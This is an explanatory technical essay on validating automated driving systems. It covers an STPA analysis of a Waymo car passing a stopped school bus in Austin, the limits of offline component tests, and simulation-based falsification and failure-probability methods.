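The case that federal investigators have described in most detail happened at about 7.55am on 12 January 2026, in clear weather. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. A school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction, stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other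 way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car drove past in the lane to its right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles had passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hit.

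The board has not yet determined the probable cause. It also began looking into another Austin violation, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

In the query it announced in November 2026, NHTSA noted that most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when the correction was complete. Cars therefore kept passing school buses after Waymo had removed one cause. The larger number of later incidents doesn't show that the correction made matters worse, because the defective release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and later incidents had more time to accumulate. The correction stopped the software from prioritizing the progress of other vehicles over waiting for the bus, but it doesn't protect against a wrong answer from Michigan. According to The Straits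 Times, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA will try to identify the causes of the later incidents in its query, which covers 2,895 vehicles.

### Analysing the school-bus case with STPA

Leveson's method for finding such causes in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), applies the STAMP model in four steps. The analysis below is a sketch based only on public information about the Austin case.

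An analyst begins with the losses that the system must avoid. Two are enough here: someone is killed or injured (L-1), and people lose the use of the road or the ride service (L-2). The analyst then draws the system boundary, in this case around the cars, the remote assistants and the company, and lists the hazards. A hazard must be a state of the whole system, so "camera failure" would not qualify. The main hazard is:

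- H-1: A car moves past a school bus that is loading or unloading pupils [L-1].

A further hazard pulls in the opposite direction:

- H-2: A car stands where it blocks traffic or an emergency vehicle [L-1, L-2].

Each hazard can be restated as a safety constraint. A car must stay still while a school bus has its signals on, and it must not block the road for longer than necessary. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles helped meet the second constraint, but in the August release it overrode the requirement to stay still for a school bus.

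The next step is to draw the control structure, with authority running downwards and feedback running upwards. NHTSA is at the top and can demand answers from Waymo or open an investigation. Waymo's management decides where and when the cars run and which software they carry. The remote assistants are below management, followed by the driving software and then the brakes and steering. Incident reports, questions from cars and sensor readings travel upwards. The remote assistants' place is debatable because the industry defines remote assistance as information or advice rather than commands. Leveson and Thomas say that a mistake in placement seldom matters much, since analysts using the method look for wrong information as well as wrong commands.

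The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions. According to Leveson and Thomas, there are exactly four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

| The control action is unsafe because | Driving software holds the car still | Remote assistant answers "No" |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | The car never stops for the bus | The bus has gone, but no answer arrives and the car blocks the lane |
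| The controller provides it | The car stays in the path of an ambulance | The bus still has its lights on and its arms out |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The car stops only after it has passed the stop arm | The answer comes so late that the car has already blocked an ambulance |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car drives on before the bus withdraws its stop arm | Does not apply, as an answer has no duration |

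On 12 January, the assistant answered "No" while the bus's signals were on, and the software then released the car too soon. The blackout involved the missing and late answers in the right-hand column. An entry has to state the context, because the same answer is correct once the bus has switched off its signals. The entry can then be reversed to give a constraint on one controller, the assistant, which must not answer "No" while the bus's signals are on.

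In the last step, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to scenarios that could cause it. Until the investigators finish, the scenarios for the assistant's answer are only possibilities. The assistant may have had a poor picture, or a still image taken between flashes of the bus's lights. The assistant may have misread a clear picture, perhaps because four other cars had just driven past the bus. The question may have been at fault, because it combines "is this a school bus?" with "are its signals active?", and "No" is a truthful answer if either part is false. Or the assistant's procedures may have rewarded quick answers.

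Other scenarios concern the software, which relied on one word from a person more than a thousand miles away when it released a car that had already stopped for the bus. Its designers could instead require a second opinion, or keep the car still for as long as the car's own cameras detect an extended stop arm. Such a rule would delay the car by a few minutes whenever the cameras were wrong. It would also leave more cars stationary, which is H-2 again, so the designers would need to check what happens when hundreds of cars follow the rule at once.

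STPA treats the company as a controller too. Waymo's decision to keep driving during school-bus hours would be an unsafe control action if its cars were still passing buses. One possible scenario is that managers believed the November correction had solved the problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stand down when documented proof shows that its cars are breaking the rules. Koopman notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. When Waymo's safety board considered the recall, it looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, though the human drivers on East Oltorf Street that morning set a low standard.

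### Does STPA find more than older methods?

After an accident, anyone can describe the scenario that caused it. STAMP is also hard to refute with accidents, because Leveson and Thomas say it omits no causes. A better test is whether analysts who use STPA on a design find problems that other analysts miss. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more, and took much less time and effort.

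Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested this with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They compared STPA with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works upwards from the ways each component can fail, and with fault trees, which work downwards from an accident to its possible causes. The students worked in three groups of seven to find software safety requirements for three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method on each system.

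| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share of the requirements found | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Mean share of the types of requirement covered | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA found the most but also took the longest, which contradicts the claim that it saves time, at least for beginners. Its share per minute was only about 10 per cent higher than FMEA's. Although there were 21 participants, each average rests on only three reports, because each group handed in one joint report per task. The shares in the top row add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers combined the three lists without removing duplicates. If so, the shares measure the length of each list rather than how much of what mattered it contained.

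*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports results less favourable to STPA. The researchers carried out an FMEA on a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and then brakes, and compared it with an earlier STPA of the same system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, making 30 different hazards in total. Eight appeared only in the FMEA. The number that only STPA found is 9 in the paper's diagram but 11 in its detailed list, apparently because two broad STPA hazards each match two narrower ones from the FMEA, so the overlap depends on which method's hazards are counted.

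STPA described causes in more detail, especially delayed or missing messages between components. But FMEA found about as many software hazards, and neither method found any that involved human error. The braking system offers little scope for human error, so this comparison is very weak evidence about cases like Austin, where a person was part of the control loop. It is also only one case study, and different analysts might have produced different lists. Still, the eight hazards that only FMEA found are evidence against the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find. A manufacturer that can afford both methods would benefit from using both.

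### Which part should change?

One reply to Leveson is that parts that all worked may still have been badly specified. Avizienis and colleagues would call the omission in the Mars lander's requirements a specification fault, and also a confirmation rule that overloads the staff in a large blackout. On this view, every failure comes from a fault, even if nobody had looked for it.

The claim also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the remote assistant does, then a component failed in Austin on 12 January, because the assistant gave a wrong answer. If the system consists only of hardware and software, as in the European Commission's definition, the car received bad information from its environment and may have handled it as its designers intended. The blackout is the better example of a system accident, because the queue could grow without any car or assistant doing anything wrong.

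Investigators also have to find something to change. Waymo changed a priority rule after the first school-bus violations and gave its cars more information after the blackout. The NTSB plans to issue recommendations about the Austin incidents, which someone will have to carry out by changing software, training or procedures. STPA itself ends with constraints on individual controllers.

The whole system still needs to be analyzed to determine the requirements for each part. Nobody could have learned from the lander's engine software alone that the legs would produce false signals. There is often also a choice of which part to change. In Washington state, the rental company could have altered its anti-theft device, or the ferry crews could have asked drivers to switch it off before sailing. Either change would have kept the ferries moving, but testing the device against its specification would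 not have revealed the need for one, because the device did what the rental company had bought it to do.

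## Do a component's errors show whether the system will fail?

Car makers test components long before they have a whole car to test. A team that builds an object detector, for example, runs it on thousands of recorded images and counts the objects it misses. Passengers care about whether the car fails, which this count doesn't predict well because some errors make failure more likely than others do. Some errors build up until the car fails, while others disappear before they affect the steering.

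In what researchers call an "offline" test, a program compares the component's output on recorded data with the right answer. In an "online" test, the component runs in closed loop, so its output moves a car, usually a simulated one.

### Accumulation

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and its software misjudges the direction of the road by a steady half a degree. The car then moves sideways at

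20 × sin 0.5° ≈ 0.17 metres per second

and uses up a margin of 1 metre in 5.7 seconds. In an offline test the same software would look excellent, because it is never wrong by more than half a degree.

Now suppose the error changes sign with every image, ten times a second. The car moves 1.7 centimetres to the left, then 1.7 centimetres back, and stays in its lane indefinitely. The average size of the error is still half a degree, so the offline score is unchanged. The calculation assumes that nothing corrects the drift, but software that also measured the car's position in the lane would steer back towards the centre.

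### Offline and online tests of steering

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well offline scores predict driving. They trained 45 neural networks to steer from camera images by imitating an expert driving program in a simulator, and varied the training data, network depth and training method. The offline score was the mean squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's. In the online test, each network had to complete 25 trips among other traffic while the expert program controlled the speed.

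When the networks were tested in a town and weather absent from their training data, the correlation between offline error and completed trips had a strength of only 0.39 among the half with the better offline scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Leaving out the worst performers tends to weaken a correlation, but a developer choosing between good candidates also compares only networks that score well offline.

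Two of the networks had similar offline errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The network that crashed could drive straight for a while and then typically turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, so steady drift does not seem to explain its crashes. Its steering record shows a large, brief error in a bend, which an average over many images hides. Codevilla and colleagues also tried to detect drift with an offline measure that adds up the errors over successive images. To their surprise, it predicted driving performance no better than the simple measure did.

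Adding test images from two cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right helped much more, raising the correlation to 0.77. An expert seldom strays off course, so the forward camera seldom records what a car would see there. The side cameras roughly supply those views, so they test whether a network would steer back. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this mismatch first among the reasons offline and online results disagree. Offline tests also tend to penalise sensible manoeuvres that differ from the expert's, and they usually contain no traffic that reacts to the car. They also don't capture the details of the controller that turns a plan into movement.

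In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) examined whether two publicly available steering networks would get the same results offline and online in 50 simulated scenarios. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The results differed in 44 per cent of scenarios for one network and 34 per cent for the other. In all of these cases, the network passed offline and failed online. In one scenario, the network's steering error stayed below 1 degree, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

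In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, the same team (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) extended the experiment to three networks and 90 scenarios. They report that the offline and online tests disagreed in 46, 63 and 60 per cent of scenarios for the three networks. This time the offline test was stricter in two of the 270 runs. In both, the results were close to the pass marks, and the short road ended before the car could drift further.

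The pass marks explain part of the disagreement. The researchers chose 2.5 degrees because a steady error of that size moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour. A steady error of 1 degree is well within the mark, but it moves the same car one metre in about seven seconds, so a longer run can easily pass offline and fail online. The researchers note that halving the mark would not change their conclusion. A steady error of 1.25 degrees would still move the car one metre in only 5.5 seconds.

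The networks were also poor drivers, which matters for what an offline result is worth. Added up over all three networks, the 2021 results are:

| Offline result | Number of runs | Runs that failed online |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 194 | 150 (77%) |
| Fail | 76 | 74 (97%) |

A bad offline result reliably predicted failure online, but this is less impressive than it looks because 83 per cent of all runs failed online. Good offline results gave almost no evidence that the car would stay in its lane.

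### Masking

Errors can also disappear on their way to the steering. Suppose a car's camera takes ten images a second and the car is closing on a vehicle ahead at 5 metres per second. The detector feeds a tracker, a program that links the detections in successive images into one moving object. When a detection is missing, the tracker fills the gap by assuming that the object has kept moving as before:

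| Image | Distance from the detector | Distance the tracker passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 m | 40.0 m |
| 2 | 39.5 m | 39.5 m |
| 3 | No detection | 39.0 m (predicted) |
| 4 | 38.5 m | 38.5 m |

The planner receives four plausible distances, and the car drives exactly as it would have without the miss. An offline test of the detector would record a missed vehicle in a quarter of the images.

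The tracker can't do this for long. If the vehicle ahead starts to brake at 6 metres per second squared just after the second image, the predicted distance is wrong by only 3 centimetres at the third image. After ten misses in a row, the error is 3 metres, and the tracker may have dropped the vehicle. A detector that misses ten images in a hundred gets the same score whether the misses are scattered or consecutive.

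Whether such misses count as failures depends partly on the definition. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from the chip maker Intel, Weast (2020) asks whether a sensor has failed if it identifies an object in 59 of 60 images. Weast counts a sensing error as a failure only if it could lead to a safety incident, such as a crash. In the 2004 vocabulary, by contrast, the detector has failed at its own boundary, and the tracker has kept the failure from spreading. The older vocabulary has a practical advantage because whether a miss is harmless depends on the rest of the car and may change when someone replaces the tracker.

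Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, measured how much a complete driving system can mask. They took 100 simulated scenarios that a system called Pylot normally completed, and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. The perception module detects objects, the prediction module forecasts their movements and the planning module chooses the car's path. The researchers ran each experiment three times and reported these average failure rates:

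| Module disturbed | Small errors | Moderate errors | Extreme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 3% of runs (errors up to 10%) | 6% (up to 20%) | 19% (up to 50%) |
| Prediction | 1% (up to 0.1 m) | 17% (up to 0.5 m) | 45% (up to 1 m) |
| Planning | 3% (up to 0.1 m) | 15% (up to 0.2 m) | 31% (up to 0.5 m) |

Moderate errors therefore made the system fail in at most 17 per cent of runs on average. (The 6 per cent for perception may be slightly too high, since the three repetitions listed in the paper average about 4 per cent.) Pylot masked most of the disturbances, although a real car that failed on one trip in six would be unusable. The errors were random, and a closed loop generally copes better with random errors than with a steady bias of the same size, so a consistent fault in one module could well have caused more failures.

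Errors seem to matter more when they arise closer to the steering, where fewer components can still correct them. Errors of up to half a metre caused failure in 17 per cent of runs when they were in the predictions and in 31 per cent when they were in the planned path.

### Weighting errors by danger

An offline test would be more useful if it gave dangerous errors more weight than harmless ones. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, weight each perception error by the braking or steering that it would demand. For a missed vehicle ahead that moves at constant speed, the required braking is

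*a* = Δ*v*² / (2(*R* − Δ*v* · *t*))

where Δ*v* is the closing speed, *R* the distance to the vehicle and *t* the car's reaction time, which the researchers set at 0.3 seconds. The term Δ*v* · *t* is the part of the gap that closes before the brakes act.

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a vehicle 50 metres ahead requires braking of 1.1 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly notice. At 15 metres it requires 4.2, just above the level the researchers call critical, and at 8 metres it requires 10, about as hard as a car can brake. An ordinary detection score counts each of these vehicles, if undetected, as one miss. The full formula also allows for the missed vehicle speeding up or slowing down. The score for a miss is the hardest braking required at any moment while the vehicle remains undetected.

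Phantoms, meaning detections of objects that do not exist, need a different measure because their main harm is unnecessary braking. Kaul and colleagues multiply the average deceleration a phantom would require by how long the phantom lasts, which gives a loss of speed. One phantom, about 20 metres ahead of the car, lasted 19 seconds and scored 7.2 metres per second. A third measure gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer round an object.

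The researchers applied these measures to three perception systems and two public collections of recorded drives. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below the chosen thresholds for danger. Weighting the errors also reversed the ranking of two systems on one collection. AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint but about 50 per cent more unnecessary braking, because its phantoms lasted longer.

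The finding that most perception errors are harmless depends on several assumptions, not all of which bias the result in the same direction. The check for possible collisions ignores lanes and road edges, so it exaggerates some dangers. In one of the collections, about 90 per cent of the missed cars that the check rated critical were not in the car's path.

Other dangers, however, may not show up in the recordings. In one example, the detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. The required braking peaked at a moderate 2.4 metres per second squared, then fell to zero as both vehicles slowed to a stop. But the recorded car presumably slowed because its driver had seen the vehicle ahead. A car that relied on this detector might have kept going, and the required braking would then have kept rising. Like the forward-camera tests of 2018, a safety-weighted score is computed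 offline, so it doesn't account for how the system's own driving would change what happens next. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for selecting errors to study, not as a substitute for closed-loop validation.

Another way to weight an error is to include how badly a collision would hurt someone. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give each missed object a weight

*W* = *C* × *I*

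where *C* is its criticality and *I* the severity of a possible collision, both between 0 and 1. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents, which take into account the speed of impact and, for pedestrians, their age. Criticality depends on how soon the object could collide with the car or pass close to it. If a collision is *τ* seconds away, the formula is

*C* = 1 / (1 + e^(3(*τ* − 2.5)))

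which gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at two and a half seconds and 0.01 at four. The final score for object detection counts the worst miss 16 times and the next worst four times, so that a string of good detections cannot hide a dangerous miss.

In one simulated scene, a car approached a junction while an undetected vehicle came from the left on a collision course. Over 28 images, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04. A standard score called F1, which combines the share of real objects detected with the share of detections that are real, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The researchers chose the scene to show how the two scores can differ, and they produced the misses with a statistical model of a sensor, not a real detector. They acknowledge that standard scores and safety scores agree in most scenarios.

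The constants in such formulas are partly value judgments. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier metric from the same laboratory. It multiplies the score by 0 if a missed object could lead to a probable death, by 0.5 for a risk of serious injury and by 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries. Accident data can support the order of these numbers, but not the choice of 0.5 over 0.4. The scores are useful for comparing detectors, but they are not probabilities, and estimating crash rates from perception errors requires a different kind of model.

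### Unfamiliar input

Neural networks are most likely to make errors on out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike their training data. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) argues that engineers should judge such input by its effect on the whole robot. Its example is a delivery drone with a camera. The flight will probably continue safely if the drone's detector misses a distant bird because the breed was not in the training data, but the drone may crash if the detector misses a nearby tree. A measure of unfamiliarity alone could easily rate the bird as the greater problem.

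Another reason to look at the whole system is that a component's errors can be related over time. Standard machine learning methods assume that test images are independent of each other. But if a drone trained on daytime images flies at night, every image will be dark and its errors are likely to persist, so a tracker that can bridge one missed detection will not help much. The drone's own behaviour also affects what it sees. If engineers collected the training data with a slow and cautious drone, a faster one may make other drones react in ways that the data doesn't include.

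The rest of the robot may also compensate by using another sensor, slowing down or landing, so the same unfamiliar image can be dangerous for one robot and harmless for another that uses the same network. The compensation also needs checking in context, because a drone that lands whenever its camera becomes unreliable might land on a busy road.

Judging an input by its effect on the robot is difficult in practice because engineers have to know the effect, which is hardest to work out for situations nobody foresaw. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images doesn't require this knowledge, but it would stop the drone for the bird. Sinha and colleagues offer no general solution. They leave the question of how many consecutive missed detections would cause a failure to future research, and their paper contains no experiments. Still, their argument gives a good reason not to treat a count of unfamiliar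 inputs as a count of likely failures.

### When component tests do predict failure

Component tests take much less time than closed-loop tests. In the 2021 steering study, one simulated scenario took up to 20 or 30 minutes, and the whole set of more than 700 took around 350 hours. Component tests are also easier to repeat, because recorded images stay the same. When Wang and colleagues applied extreme disturbances to Pylot's perception, 9 per cent of closed-loop runs failed in one repetition and 29 per cent in another.

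Offline tests can also use images of real roads, whereas most online tests rely on a simulator, whose results may be misleading. Ul Haq and colleagues compared simulated drives with matching stretches of real video. For one of their three networks, the average steering error differed by more than 2.5 degrees in a third of the pairs, and it was always larger on the simulated images. Some of that network's online failures may therefore be due more to the simulator than to the network.

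Component tests also help to locate defects. A collision in a simulator does not show which module needs repair, so MoDitector records the output of every module and compares it with the true state of the simulated world, allowing for errors passed on from other modules. If perception places a cyclist half a metre too far to the left, MoDitector shifts the cyclist's true path by the same amount before evaluating the forecast, so that it does not count perception's error as a prediction error. The method works best when only one module is faulty, but of 265 collisions that an older search tool produced in Pylot, 190 did not come from one module alone.

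Because online tests take a lot of resources, Ul Haq and colleagues looked for rules for when an offline result could replace them. The rules were based on the type of road, the weather and other features of a scenario. None predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71 per cent accuracy, and the rules differed from one network to the next.

More recent results show a closer link between offline scores and closed-loop performance, at least for whole driving systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the published scores of eight systems on NAVSIM, an offline benchmark whose score includes collisions and progress along the route, and Bench2Drive, which tests driving in closed loop. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90. Earlier research had found no reliable correlation between closed-loop performance and the traditional offline measures,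 which give the distance between the planned path and the one actually driven.

With only eight systems, the offline ranking can put the wrong system first even when the correlation is 0.90. The correlation would still be 0.90 if the systems swapped places in pairs (first with second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth, and seventh with eighth), and a buyer who trusted the offline ranking would then choose the second-best system. The study did find systems whose order changed between the benchmarks.

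In one of its results, the offline collision score had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score, while the offline progress score reached 0.83. The low figure does not show that offline collision scores fail to predict collisions, because Bench2Drive, the closed-loop test, also takes off points for driving slowly or running out of time. Very cautious systems therefore did well offline and badly in the closed-loop test. An offline score can only be expected to predict failure if both tests define failure in the same way.

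Component scores are therefore most useful for rejecting a bad component early and for diagnosing its faults. They predict the system's behaviour best when the test includes situations the system would get itself into and the score reflects what matters for driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one offline test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts. The closed-loop test is needed even when a new component scores better than the old one. Waymo's new prediction method of August 2025 may well have been more accurate than the old one, but combined with an existing rule about priority vehicles, it made cars drive past stopped school buses.

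## How are failures found without looking inside the system?

A closed-loop test shows whether a car fails in one situation, which someone has to choose. Because a mature system passes in nearly all situations, engineers let a computer search for the ones where it fails, usually in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. This is called falsification. Most falsification programs treat the system as a black box, so the same program can test a car, a drone or an aircraft's warning system.

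### The parts of a search

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem in a form that fits all these machines. The system under test acts in a simulated environment, which for a driverless car might be a street with a pedestrian crossing. Anything that can vary between runs is a disturbance, such as when a pedestrian steps out, the pedestrian's speed or the noise in the car's sensors. The car's software and the simulator's rules stay the same, so the list of disturbances **x** determines the whole run, *f*(**x**). Engineers also need a model *p*(**x**) of how likely each list is in real traffic, which they build from expert judgment or recorded data.

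Let *F* again be the set of runs that count as failures. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

- Falsification: find any **x** for which *f*(**x**) belongs to *F*.
- Most-likely-failure analysis: among all such **x**, find the one with the highest *p*(**x**).
- Failure probability estimation: calculate the probability *P* that *f*(**x**) belongs to *F* when **x** follows the model *p*.

Finding just any failure can be too easy. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that an oncoming car can always swerve into the autonomous car's lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid that collision. Engineers learn more from a failure that is likely to happen on a real road.

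### Lowering the safety score

Random trials are slow because a simple pass gives no hint about where to look next. A robustness score does give one, since it measures by how much a run kept or broke a rule. The search can then look for disturbances that lower the score. Simulated annealing, one of the older methods in the survey, works like this:

1. Pick the disturbances at random, run the simulation and compute the score.
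2. Change the disturbances a little and run it again.
3. If the new score is lower, continue from the new disturbances. If it is higher, continue from them anyway with probability e^(−*β*(new score − old score)).
4. Repeat until the score falls below zero, which means that the system has failed.

Suppose the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, and the latest run exceeded that distance by 0.6 metres. A small change produces a run that exceeds it by 0.9 metres. With *β* = 5, the search accepts this safer run with probability e^(−1.5), or about 22 per cent. Accepting some safer runs helps because the search could otherwise get stuck. For example, the gap may widen if the pedestrian steps out slightly earlier or slightly later, even though stepping out three seconds later would cause a collision.

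This kind of search only needs the simulator to return a score. Its main weakness is the number of possible lists of disturbances. With five options at each of 10 moments there are about 10 million, and with 20 moments there are about 95 trillion.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure by building the list of disturbances one moment at a time. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. The program acts as the system's opponent, choosing a disturbance at each moment and receiving the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as its reward. It also receives a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the system missed failing if the run ends safely.

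Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failing run has the highest total reward. Suppose the simulated car crashes either after one event with a probability of one in a million or after five events with a probability of one in ten each. The rewards are ln(10⁻⁶) = −13.8 and 5 × ln(0.1) = −11.5. The second crash is ten times as likely as the first, and its higher reward steers the search toward it.

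Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not see. The search therefore controlled only the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same flight, so the search could return to any promising moment and try a different continuation. It stored the sequences as a tree, followed the branches with the best rewards so far, and occasionally tried one it had explored little.

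The failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The researchers took 100 starting situations from a statistical model of American air traffic and allowed the search 2,000 attempts at each. It found a near collision in 18 of the situations.

The 18 per cent is not a failure rate, because the search started from risky situations and steered the aircraft towards danger. In nearly six million encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had an estimated near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000, about a fifth lower than that of the system it was meant to replace.

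In several of the 18 cases, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot took to respond to the first instruction. In one of these, the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft, and an instruction to reverse then came too late because the pilot again needed time to respond. Nothing in the simulation had malfunctioned, so this was a system accident in Leveson's sense. In other cases, pilots at first manoeuvred against the instruction, which the researchers considered very unusual.

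Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side with the same random seeds, and rewarded the search only when the new system failed and the old one did not. A car company could use this method before releasing a software update. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the kind of failure this comparison is meant to find, though the search would have found it only if the simulator included school buses with flashing lights. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), researchers have since extended adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, driving and large language models.

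### Estimating a very small probability

To estimate how often a system fails, the obvious method is plain sampling: draw *N* lists of disturbances from *p*, run them all and count the failures. For rare failures, the relative error of the result is about 1/√(*NP*). If the true probability is one in a million and the error should be 10 per cent, then

*N* = 1 / (10⁻⁶ × 0.1²) = 10⁸

At one second per run, 100 million runs take more than three years.

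Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing the disturbances from a different distribution *q*, called the proposal, under which failures are common. It then corrects for the exaggeration. The estimate is

*P̂* = (1/*N*) Σ [*p*(**x**ᵢ) / *q*(**x**ᵢ)] × 1{*f*(**x**ᵢ) ∈ *F*}

where the last factor is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it does not. If the proposal makes a certain disturbance a thousand times as common as it really is, a failure with that disturbance counts as only a thousandth of a failure.

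A proposal might make the same one-in-a-million failure happen in half of all runs, while keeping the different ways of failing in their real proportions. Each failure then has a weight of two millionths. In 100 runs an engineer can expect 50 failures, give or take 5, which is an error of 10 per cent. If 53 runs fail, the estimate is 0.53 × 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.06 in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about a hundred million runs to be as accurate.

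Under the perfect proposal, every run would fail and every weight would equal *P*, so a single run would give the exact answer. But as Corso and colleagues note, the formula for this proposal contains *P*, so nobody can construct it without already knowing the answer.

Engineers therefore approximate it in stages. The cross-entropy method, one of the most common, starts with a batch of runs from the ordinary distribution, and perhaps none of them fail. It keeps the 10% of runs that came closest to failure and fits a new distribution to their disturbances. In the pedestrian example, the new distribution might favour people who step out late from behind a van. The next batch comes from this distribution and contains runs that come closer to failure. The method repeats these steps until a good share of runs fail. A final batch then goes into the estimator above.

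### Bayesian safety validation

The cross-entropy method ranks runs by how close they came to failing, so it can't be used when a test returns only pass or fail. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such cases. It fits a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of the system that a computer can evaluate almost instantly. The surrogate predicts the chance of failure under any conditions from test results under similar conditions, and its uncertainty grows with the distance from the nearest test.

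They tried it on a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. A flight simulator drew the images, and a test failed if the network missed the runway. Only two conditions varied, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. In each round the method chose three new tests:

1. one where the surrogate was least certain, to find failures in unexplored conditions;
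2. one where the surrogate predicted a failure chance near 50 per cent, to locate the edge of a failure region;
3. one drawn at random from the conditions where it predicted failure, with common conditions more likely.

The first two choices also favoured common conditions, but less and less as the rounds went on. After each round the method ran the real network on the three tests and fitted the surrogate again. At the end it divided the two conditions into a grid of 500 by 500 points and calculated

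*P̂* = Σ *p*(**x**ᵢ) *g*(**x**ᵢ) / Σ *p*(**x**ᵢ)

where *g* is 1 at points where the surrogate predicts failure and 0 elsewhere.

Of the 999 tests, 571 failed. The estimated failure probability was 0.58 per cent, and the estimate settled after just over 400 tests. Plain sampling would have produced only about 6 failures in 999 tests and a relative error of around 40 per cent.

Nobody knows the network's true failure probability, so the researchers checked the method on artificial problems with known answers. On a problem with a similarly shaped failure region, the method's error was less than 1 per cent after 999 tests. When the researchers instead spread the test points over the conditions in advance, the same surrogate's error was at least 26 per cent.

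Each test in the runway study used a single image, so the 0.58 per cent is the chance of missing the runway in one image, not the chance of a bad landing. The method would work equally well on a complete landing, but each test would take longer.

### Searching around near misses

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a program that looks for near misses in simulated drives where nothing went wrong. It uses speeds, positions and turning rates to work out which vehicles and pedestrians came close to the car or could have crossed its path. It cuts a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each of the riskiest moments, then restarts the simulation there with a small change, such as a different vehicle model or steering angle for the nearest road user.

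The researchers tested two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, in the simulator CARLA. Foresee found 122 collisions on average with 10-second clips, up to four near misses per drive and four variations of each. Choosing the moments at random led to 53 collisions, and a rival method that chose moments when the camera images looked unfamiliar to a neural network led to 88. This agrees with Sinha and colleagues' argument that unfamiliar input is a poor measure of danger, although the rival method did slightly better than Foresee on one scenario.

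For InterFuser, Naziri and Stocco also ran an exhaustive search that tried variations around every second of every drive. It took about 43 days of computing and found 233 collisions, while Foresee found 94, or 40 per cent as many. Foresee's true coverage may be higher, because clips that start one second apart overlap, so the exhaustive search can count the same conflict several times.

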